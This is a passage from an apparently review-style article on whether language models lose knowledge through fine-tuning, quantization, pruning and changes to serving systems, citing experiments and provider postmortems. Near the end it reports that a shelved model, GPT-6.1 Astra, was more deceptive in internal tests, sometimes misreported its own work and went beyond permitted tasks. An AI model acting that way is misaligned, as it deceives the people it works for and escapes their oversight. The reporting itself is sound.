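The penalty is 1 bit when β is 50%, 0.15 bits when β is 10%, and zero when β is zero. Training therefore removes the old behaviour, and the paper also proves this for behaviours that overlap.

Their formula for the speed of this decline makes it look less severe, because the decline slows as β falls. Without overlap, if β takes 10 units of time to fall from 50% to 10%, it takes about 90 to reach 1% and another 890 to reach 0.1%. In this theory, the old behaviour is suppressed but stays intact inside the model throughout. With replay, β settles at exactly the share of the training data that shows the old behaviour.

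For reinforcement learning, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan assume a target that already includes some proportion of the old behaviour, and they prove that the best solution keeps that proportion. Training also barely disturbs an old behaviour that is far from the new one. Much of the retention is therefore assumed, and finite batches can undermine it. If the old behaviour makes up 1% of the target, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing none of it. Drawing 10% of each batch from old examples cuts that chance to less than 0.1%.

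A model that retains an old behaviour after one update can still lose it over many. In the method analysed, the target is the previous model with its probabilities tilted towards high rewards. If the new behaviour earns enough extra reward to divide the old one's odds by 2.7, the old behaviour's probability, β, drops from 50% to 27%. If each update started from the previous result and divided the odds by 2.7 again, β would be 0.7% after five updates.

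The main text reports no experiments, and other researchers' measurements only partly match the theory. Replay prevented forgetting in tests by Marek and colleagues, as the theory predicts. But the theory doesn't include prompts, which in practice indicate which behaviour a model should use. A model trained on Verilog can write more Verilog when asked for it and answer science questions as before. Marek and colleagues had to account for this when measuring forgetting, so they began each training text with a label for its source. Without the label, nothing would indicate which kind of text to predict, and the model's measured error would rise even if it had forgotten nothing. The supervised labels that beat reinforcement learning are harder to reconcile with the theory, since they too came from the new task alone.

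### Fragility after long pretraining

More pretraining can make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pretraining always performed better. After fine-tuning on a dataset of conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions, and about 2% lower on several standard tests, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They found no such reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

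The saved versions came from a single run whose learning rate changed along the way, which might have caused the effect. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained separate small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining. The damage from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate grew in the same way. Choosing the best learning rate for each model prevented the decline in some tasks but not in others.

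They prove a version of this for a linear network that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a pattern of strength s lowers the squared error by s², but noise can then disturb that pattern, which adds 2dγ²s to the error, where d is the network's width and γ² is the variance of the noise. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the added error is 0.5s. Learning a pattern of strength 0.3 then lowers the error by 0.09, but the noise adds 0.15, so a network that will later be exposed to this noise does better without learning the pattern. For fine-tuning, they prove that such a decline is inevitable if the new task differs enough from the old one and nothing restrains the weights. Restraining the weights delays the decline but makes the network somewhat worse at the new task.

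Marek and colleagues also found that heavily pretrained models forget more, which they attribute to a lack of spare capacity. Their own tests suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. Models of the same size and with the same error on English text forgot less after pretraining at a higher learning rate, which tends to leave the weights in a flatter region of the loss. Limited capacity and sensitivity to weight changes probably both matter. Neither implies that the number of updates determines how much a model forgets, since long pretraining can leave a model fragile before its first update.

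### Predicting which facts survive

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, try to predict whether individual facts survive fine-tuning. They track each fact's margin, which is the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by that of the most likely wrong answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the most likely wrong answer 20%, the margin is 1.1. The model has forgotten the fact once the margin drops below zero.

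The researchers did one reference run before the runs they wanted to predict, then repeated parts of it with tiny changes to the weights. The margins changed almost in proportion to these changes, and predictions for other small changes correlated with the results at 0.974 to 0.998. Yet five predictions of forgetting based on these measurements failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change about 18 times larger than any the researchers had checked.

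They therefore settled for an upper limit on the probability of forgetting:

exp[−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3))].

In this formula, a is the lowest margin in the reference run, minus a small safety allowance. V measures how much the margin varies with the random order of examples, and c is the most that one step can move the margin. R measures how much the fact's sensitivity to changes shifts during the run. With a = 1, V = 0.05 and c = 0.1, the limit is 1.5% if R is 0.2 and 28% if R is 0.6, and the formula gives no guarantee if R reaches 1.

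Su and Zhang tested the bound in 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed, with models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It certified 24% of the facts that had survived the reference run, meaning it put their risk of being forgotten below 5%. The models forgot none of these facts in 34,256 trials, although the bound allowed for about 131 losses. A simpler version that sets R to zero certified 81% of the facts but failed in 14 of the combinations, always on facts for which R was at least as large as a. Most such facts survived anyway, so the full bound is safe but very cautious.

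The mathematical guarantee applies to a linear approximation, and the evidence that it carries over to real models comes only from the experiments. Those experiments used LoRA, plain gradient descent and runs of 40 or 80 steps. With Adam, which is more commonly used to train language models, the responses stopped being proportional after about ten steps. Checking a model this way also takes the equivalent of 38 to 68 extra runs.

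### Sequences of updates

Most of these studies update the model only once. Those that update it several times usually measure forgetting as the drop from a task's best earlier score to its final score, a measure described in *ReCoLoRA* (2026). *FOREVER* (2026) tested a replay method with a schedule inspired by forgetting curves, using Qwen3-0.6B on a series of language tasks. The method beat the strongest alternative by 0.9 points. This is a small gain over methods that already limit forgetting, and it doesn't show what would happen over dozens of updates.

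*In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a curve for four updates, each with 500 new facts. The method lets a weight move only within the range that still rounds to its value in the released file, so the file stays identical bit for bit. Recall of the first 500 facts developed as follows:

| Updates so far | Recall of the first 500 facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9% |
| 2 | 33.5% |
| 3 | 19.9% |
| 4 | 15.7% |

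By the end, the model had lost 69% of its original recall. At that average rate of loss, 2% would remain after ten later updates. However, the last update did proportionally less damage than the two before it, and four measurements are too few to show whether the loss levels off. The experiment did not include a comparison run without the limits on movement. Those limits cause some of the difficulty, because each update uses up part of the room the next one needs.

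Among these tests, the four-task sequence by Marek and colleagues is equally long and shows no loss, but its tasks were simple and its replay was unrestricted. They warn that longer sequences could bring other problems, including loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. Su and Zhang cite work by Gupta and colleagues, who edited facts in language models one after another and found that forgetting was gradual at first and then abrupt, so good early results do not guarantee good later ones.

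## Experiments on quantized and pruned language models

Developers want a compressed model to answer as the original did, and at 8 bits per weight, test scores stay almost the same. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On a standard set of knowledge and reasoning tests, the 8-bit versions kept 99.75% of the original score on average, and the 4-bit versions kept 99.36%. *Towards Green AI* (2026) also found that most 8-bit scores were within 2.5% of the original, but its 4-bit results varied with the method and the task.

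Losses are much larger when developers use some methods that quantize models to below 4 bits, or when they remove weights. The table adds scores for Llama-3-8B from *All for 1-Bit* (2026) and for a pruned Phi-3 model from *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in long documents.

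| Model | Compression | Test | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 bits, GPTQ | MMLU | 68.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 bits, GPTQ | MMLU | 68.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 bits, GPTQ | GSM8K | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 bits, GPTQ | RULER | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4 bits, GPTQ | MMLU | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.50 bits, STBLLM | Average of seven language tests | 72.5 | 29.4 |
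| Llama-3-8B | 2.88 bits, BiLLM | Same seven tests | 72.5 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.51 bits, ARB-LLM | Same seven tests | 72.5 | 46.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 30% pruned, SliceGPT | MMLU | 76.1 | 53.6 |

Guessing would score about 25 on the seven language tests.

Pruning seems to do more damage than quantization for the space it saves. Storing weights in 4 bits shrinks a model to about a quarter of its size, and it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by only 1.4 points, while SliceGPT's 30% setting lowered Phi-3 Medium's by 22.5. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and SliceGPT deletes whole rows and columns of weights, which is more restrictive than deleting single weights. Still, the result fits the calculation by Isik and colleagues, which gave no reason to remove many weights and keep the rest at high precision. Models also differ in how much pruning they withstand. *Pruning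 via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that after the Wanda method removed half the weights, perplexity was 9.8 for a Mistral model and 55.6 for a Llama-3 model.

### Long documents and long reasoning

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on tasks with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and on tasks that require long written answers. The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than a point on average. The three 4-bit methods, AWQ, GPTQ and BNB-nf4, lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points.

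Some individual results were far from the averages. On a test of finding a fact hidden in long text, in 26 languages, BNB-nf4 quantization cut the score of Llama-3.1-70B by 59 points but raised that of Qwen-2.5-72B by 0.6. Part of the damage was that the quantized model more often gave no facts at all. When asked to write biographies, the original Llama-3.1-70B made no checkable claim in 29% of its answers, and the BNB-nf4 version made none in 52%. The quantized model may still have the knowledge but fail to state it.

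How much compression harms reasoning depends on the model's size and the difficulty of the problem. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At 4 bits, Qwen3-30B lost less than 4 points on most reasoning tests, but the smaller Qwen3-4B lost far more on a set of competition mathematics problems. A pruned model in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) also lost more on harder problems, dropping 1.9 points on GSM8K and 14.0 on competition problems.

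Small errors have more chances to matter in a long chain of reasoning, but many compressed models fail specifically because they don't stop reasoning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that in up to 52% of the failures it examined, the quantized model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) tested pruned models on hard mathematics problems that they had solved before pruning. One model with half its weights removed still solved 68% of the problems, never finished its reasoning on 19%, and gave a wrong answer to 13%. Another, with 70% removed, failed to finish on 99%.

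### Scores that hide changed answers

Compression can change many of a model's answers without changing its score. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after compression 50 of its right answers become wrong and 50 of its wrong answers become right. The score is still 70%, but one answer in ten has switched between right and wrong. Someone who relied on the 700 correct answers would now find about one in 14 of them wrong.

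*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization schemes on seven tests. Accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the paper calls flips. Only one scheme, which used 8 bits, caused almost no flips.

Rounding corrects about as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices, which tends to be smaller when the model is wrong. For Llama2-70B on MMLU, the average gap was 0.76 for correct answers and 0.43 for incorrect ones. Rounding acts like a small random disturbance, so it mostly changes answers where the gap is small. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. Because each question has four options, a wrong answer that changes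 also has roughly at least a one-in-three chance of becoming correct.

When a model was nearly undecided between answers, a flip represents little lost information. But Dutta and colleagues found that models with many flips also wrote worse replies in a test of two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4. Flips can also come from restarting a model, changing the software that runs it or grouping requests differently. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who subtract these flips.

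*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with the originals. The share of tokens for which the model's first choice flipped was close to the average total variation distance between the two models' predictions, so at a distance of 0.04, about 4% of first choices flip. KL divergence, which developers report more often, is harder to interpret because flips grow roughly with its square root. If a small change to the model doubles in size, the number of flips doubles but the KL divergence quadruples.

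Every copy in this experiment read the same fixed text, so a changed token couldn't affect the next one. In real use, a changed token can affect the ones after it, so a change early in an answer may lead to a different answer.

### Scaling laws for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and fitted a formula for the loss that quantization adds after training:

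added loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c).

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight, and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponents a and b were similar, so the added loss depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. If both exponents were 0.5, quantization would add ten times as much loss to a model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter as to a model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Beyond some point, more pretraining would make the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same rounding error destroys more information.

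*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached the same conclusion from released models but gave a different explanation: weights barely move late in training, and rounding pushes them outside the narrow range in which they have recently varied.

A falling learning rate would also narrow that range, and later work found that the learning rate mattered more than the amount of data. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantized saved versions of models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the damage from quantization rose early, then stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant. It rose sharply when the developers lowered the rate at the end of training. In a controlled test, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues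 trained a 160-million-parameter model on 10 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the rate at the end of each run, and found about the same damage in every run.

Kumar and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over each run, so their longer runs differed in learning-rate schedule as well as in the amount of data. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated part of that experiment, keeping the rate constant until a late drop, the damage from quantization grew more slowly with data at one model size and stayed level at another. They link the effect to the flatter regions of the loss that training at high learning rates tends to reach.

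The amount of training data may still have some effect. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) studied models rounded to 4 bits during training and found that the error from rounding rose by 22% on average when the data grew tenfold. If that trend continued, a hundredfold increase would raise the error by about 49%. Heavily trained models often degrade more when quantized, but the evidence no longer supports the simple explanation that their weights hold too much information to round without damage.

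Kumar and colleagues also proposed that a model trained at low precision behaves like a smaller model at full precision. Later scaling laws, including the one in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), kept this idea. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of parameters, N, by a factor ρ between 0 and 1 that depends on the format. They found that ρ can be predicted from how accurately the format stores random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Rate-distortion theory sets a limit on this accuracy.

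When a developer combines two kinds of compression, their values of ρ multiply. If rounding has a ρ of 0.9 and pruning 0.7, a billion-parameter model trained with both performs like an uncompressed one with 630 million parameters. At 4 bits, the common number formats came close to the theoretical limit. The law describes models with 30 to 200 million parameters that were trained in the compressed format from the start, so it doesn't predict the effect of rounding a model after training.

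### Stored knowledge at 8 and 4 bits

Individual facts can disappear without a noticeable change in average loss. Allen-Zhu and Li quantized language models that they had trained on fictional biographies. At 16-bit precision, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding to 8 bits left this capacity almost unchanged, but rounding to 4 bits cut it by more than half, to about 0.7 bits per parameter according to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026). *Saying, Not Knowing* also reports that heavily quantized small models still write rare words that they can no longer define.

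Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, repeated the biography test with models of up to 50 million parameters. They also tried quantization-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded weights during training. The table shows how many bits of knowledge their 25-million-parameter model stored per parameter. At 16-bit precision, it stored 1.72 bits per parameter. Ternary weights can take only three values.

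| Precision | Rounded after training, GPTQ | Trained at this precision, gradual learning-rate decay | Trained at this precision, late decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The 4-bit result after rounding looks hard to reconcile with that of Llama-3.1-8B, which lost only 1.4 points on MMLU at the same precision. The difference is probably partly due to the test models being full of arbitrary facts, with little redundancy. The tests also differ, since choosing one of four options takes at most 2 bits, but a full score for a birth date requires the exact day.

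The measure also exaggerates some losses. It adds up the model's surprisal over all of a person's details and compares the total with that from guessing. Suppose a model stores 40 bits about someone but then becomes so confident in a wrong birth month that this one error adds 35 bits of surprisal. The measured amount falls to 5 bits, although every other fact is intact.

Something similar happened to the ternary models under gradual decay, which gained knowledge and then seemed to lose most of it. But Paudel and Sheshappanavar examined 11 collapsed versions and found that the whole rise in error came from the birth month, which the models had never learned to predict. They write that it is unsettled how much of the collapse is lost knowledge. Likewise, a score of zero after rounding means only that the model's probabilities were no better than guesses.

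### Losses larger than the minimum

A file with 8 bits per weight has room for any 4-bit version of the same model, so the best 8-bit version can't be worse than the best 4-bit one. Practical methods can still produce an 8-bit version that does worse. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on questions about patient records. The model answered 95.3% correctly at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and 65.1% at 8 bits. At least 27 of the 30 points lost at 8 bits were therefore avoidable and came from the quantization method.

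The number of bits also doesn't predict the order of the three methods for Llama-3-8B in the first table, where the one that used the most bits scored lowest. Settings matter as well as methods. Kurtić and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 10 points lower with 8-bit integers than with 8-bit floating-point numbers. They reduced the gap to 0.7 points by tuning the procedure. Different settings and tests may also explain why von Rad and colleagues found a large loss of reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ at 4 bits, while Kurtić and colleagues found none on GSM8K.

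In the biography test, rounding to 4 bits left 0.14 bits of knowledge per parameter, but a model trained at that precision stored 1.23, so the 4-bit format can hold more than rounding preserved. A ternary weight can hold up to 1.58 bits, and the best ternary result in the table is 0.41. That gap doesn't show how much another method could improve on 0.41, because ordinary training also leaves most of the space in 16-bit weights unused.

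Some losses are still unavoidable, because a file with 1 bit per parameter can't hold 1.72 bits of independent facts per parameter.

### Compressing more than once

None of these experiments takes one model through many rounds of compression and fine-tuning, or follows a long chain of models, each distilled from the one before. A few test short sequences of these steps.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar lowered a model's precision in stages during training, from 16 bits to 8, then 4, then ternary, and raised the learning rate again at each stage. The model did better than one trained in ternary throughout with gradual learning-rate decay, but worse than one trained in ternary throughout with late decay. Using the same staged learning rates with ternary precision from the start brought no gain, so the benefit came from the higher-precision stages. In this experiment, three successive compressions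 did less harm than starting at the lowest precision, but the model kept seeing the same biographies and could relearn what a stage had damaged.

Retraining can also repair the damage from a single severe compression. Rounding a finished 16-bit model to ternary weights left no measurable knowledge, but when the researchers trained such a model further with ternary weights, it reached the level of one trained that way from scratch. Repair was harder after the collapse. The researchers returned three collapsed models to a safe learning rate for 250 passes through the data, and these averaged 0.13 to 0.16 bits per parameter, while a new model reached 0.27 in the same time.

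SmolLM3 offers a test of whether successive rounds of training make a model harder to compress. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized a copy of the model to 3 bits after each of its later training stages. The damage from quantization fell after training on long texts, rose sharply after training on reasoning, and fell again after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. The released model, a weighted average of two of these versions, was damaged less than either.

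Each of those copies came from unrounded weights, and quantization-aware training also stores the weights at high precision alongside the rounded ones. So neither experiment tests repeated training from rounded weights, where errors should accumulate.

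## Observations of models in service

A file of weights that nobody changes holds the same numbers after a year in service as on the day of its release. It has lost nothing, and even Straňák exempts frozen weights from his predicted decay. Users still report from time to time that a model has got worse. If the weights are the same, the decline must have another cause:

- The world changes, so answers that were right at training time become wrong.
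- The provider replaces the model, sometimes under the same name.
- The serving system changes. This is the hardware and software that runs the weights, directs requests to servers and adds settings or instructions.
- The inputs change. Users ask harder questions, or a program feeds the model its own earlier output, as in the repeated translations.
- The evaluation changes. Testers switch to other questions or another scoring method, or users who know a model better notice more of its mistakes.

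If a model in service holds less information than it did before, the provider must have replaced its weights with those of another model or with a more heavily rounded copy. Majumdar's reliability ceiling can't explain a decline, because it doesn't depend on how long a model has been in service.

### When the world changes

A model can become less useful even if its weights never change. Suppose a model has learned for certain whether a museum opens on Mondays, both answers were equally likely beforehand, and the museum has a 10% chance of reversing its policy each year. On the day of training, the weights carry 1 bit about the current policy. They carry 0.53 bits after one year, 0.32 after two, and 0.08 after five. The Markov chain here is the museum's policy over time, and the weights record only its first state. They still carry the full bit about the policy on the day of training, but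 the developer has to update them to regain the lost accuracy about the current one.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of ageing in small prediction models. They tested four types of model, from a simple linear formula to a small neural network, on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and compared the model's initial error with its error on data from a later date. The error grew with age in 91% of the combinations.

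Vela and colleagues conclude that AI models "do not remain static", but each model in their simulations stayed exactly as it was after training, and only the data it had to predict was new. They argue that changes in the data can't fully explain the rise in error, because on the same dataset one model's error rose sharply after a good first year while another model stayed accurate. This shows that changes in the data affect some models more than others. But a fixed model applied to the same mix of cases has the same expected error every year, so something about the cases must have changed, even if no jump was visible in the data.

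The errors of some hospital and airport models also rose and fell in a yearly cycle. Loss of information from the weights would not explain this cycle, because lost information would not return each year.

### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known evidence that a language model got worse comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared two different versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. OpenAI offered both versions to programmers at the time. The table shows some of the results.

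| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, a puzzle about sums of squared digits | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing any text around it | 52% | 70% |
| Answering questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

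The code results depended heavily on the scoring method. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks, which made them fail when a computer ran the whole answer. With the marks removed, more of its programs were correct than the March version's. A similar formatting problem lowered the March version's score on the Wikipedia task. It could find a right answer but did not write it in the format that the surrounding software required.

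On the two number tasks, the June version stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it. The average answer about primes shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues left out the request to reason step by step, the two versions scored much closer on happy numbers, with the June version slightly ahead at 32% to 27%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study had found a change in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. The study had at first asked only about primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The March version listed the divisors to check but didn't carry out the divisions.

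Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, which gave the figures in the table. This left the question unsettled because the new test still allowed a shortcut. They drew the composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of all composites are even or end in 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to rule out such shortcuts. There is no proof that GPT-4 followed this rule, and when Chen and colleagues read eight of its March answers, they found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct.

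In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability. The better code and the happy-number scores from prompts that didn't ask for reasoning support this. For the primes, nobody showed that the June version could match the March version's score if given a better prompt. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou himself as saying that it is very difficult to tell in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

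*ChatLog* (2023), which tested ChatGPT month by month, comes closer to supporting the strong claim. ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58% in March to 48% in April, and the paper suggests that an update may have made the model forget some abilities while gaining others. This is a guess, as the researchers could not inspect the weights. On a test of recognizing emotions, the score rose from 25% in June to 29% in July and returned to 25% in September, which doesn't look like steady loss.

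### Faults in the serving system

Providers can investigate a drop in quality using data that outsiders lack. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the worse answers its Claude models gave in August and early September of that year to three faults in the company's servers.

From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The system tended to send a user's next request to the same server as the last, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

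The second fault was a configuration error that made very unlikely tokens likely, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The third was in the software that translates Anthropic's code for one type of chip. For certain workloads, the system's search for the most probable next tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. This problem appeared after engineers removed an older workaround that had hidden it.

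Anthropic fixed the routing and reversed the other two changes, and it reports that the answers recovered. If they did, the information had been in the weights throughout, because a new routing rule can't put it back. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company also denies ever lowering quality because of demand. But the account is detailed, and in it Anthropic admits that its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

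In the spring of 2026, users complained about Claude Code again. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to the product were responsible:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and it reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
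- From 16 to 20 April, an added instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. In one test, the company measured a 3% drop in performance from a change to these instructions.

Programmers who called the models directly, without Claude Code, were not affected. The users' complaints were still justified. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent analysis by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which found that the model had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it immediately. Text missing from the input caused the forgetfulness, although it looked just like what the strong claim predicts.

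### The same version tested again

Dated versions that the provider promises not to change allow a cleaner test. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to study them systematically. It wrongly cites the 2023 study of GPT-4 by Chen and colleagues as a case of change without a new version label. That study compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different.

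In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models to other programs. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, for instance because a server processes requests from different users together. So they compared each set of 24 readings with the next, and counted a change only when the shift was both large and far outside the usual fluctuation.

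The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download. A company hosting such a model can still switch to a copy with rounded weights or change its software. The method can't distinguish between these causes or show whether answers got better or worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which develops a similar detector, lists fine-tuning, quantization, distillation and new standing instructions among the changes a provider might make.

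In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) sent identical sets of prompts to one version of an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 of 14 April 2025, in September 2025, a year later, and again five weeks after that. Each round had 5,400 requests. The prompts asked the model to decide how much to invest in a start-up, and the pitch varied only in the founder's name, gender and university.

| Extra investment, in standard deviations | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
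|---|---|---|---|
| For a degree from an elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| For a French instead of a white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

As a group, the nine effects Facchini measured changed over the year by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single one passed the strictest test. The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have changed the serving system or the model itself, and the 2025 run did not record which model the server reported using. A smaller bonus for elite degrees also does not indicate lost ability, and many people would call it an improvement.

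A more dramatic case is based on far less data. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate an AI agent's work, and measured how strongly the evaluations shaped the agent's preferences. This measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a change in the serving system or a new answer format that the measuring program could not read is also plausible. Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in this version between June and December 2025.

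*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a version of Claude whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to update. One component of the bias halved over time, while a closely related one stayed exactly the same. The model's use of its optional reasoning step also changed. In June it reasoned in 59% of runs, but it reasoned in every run under the settings that later came closest to restoring the old behaviour. If Anthropic kept its promise, the weights did not change, and the paper suggests that the model may have changed its policy about when to reason rather than lost a capability.

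### Successive generations

There has been no general decline across versions of the models on offer, though they should have become worse over the years if every new version had to lose some of what the last one knew. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into one capabilities index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on it in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

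This record doesn't show what happens to one set of weights that a developer keeps updating. A new generation may start from random weights, with more parameters, data and computing power than the last. The index also follows the best model at each date, so it could rise even if one line of models got worse with every update, as long as someone else released a better one. Even where a developer built on old weights, the new data added outside information, which could outweigh a loss.

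Averages also hide losses on particular tests. *The Moving Target* (2026) gave the same 200 questions about trustworthiness to successive releases of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Scores changed by an average of 6 to 9 percentage points from one release to the next, counting rises and falls alike. The paper recommends testing every new release and does not claim that the models are getting worse.

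A successor can also be less safe than its predecessor. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify.

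Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off, and neither article attributes the result to information lost from the weights. Training that rewards a model for finishing long tasks on its own might make it overstep its instructions without erasing anything, though OpenAI has not said this happened. The case does show why a list of released models makes updating look safer than it is, since developers tend to hold back successors that turn out badly.

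### Attributing a decline to lost information

An observer can attribute a decline in performance to lost information only by comparing two known sets of weights, the second made from the first. Anyone with both files can confirm that they differ and run them on the same machine with the same software. Users of a hosted model have to trust the provider's label for the version they are using. The prompts, settings and scoring must also be identical, and the correct answers must not have changed between tests.

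The tester also has to ask enough questions. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 70% to 67% after an update, and a tester asks 500 questions before the update and 500 different ones afterwards. The measured difference typically varies by chance by about 3 points either way, as much as the drop. With 5,000 questions each time, the variation falls to about 0.9 points.

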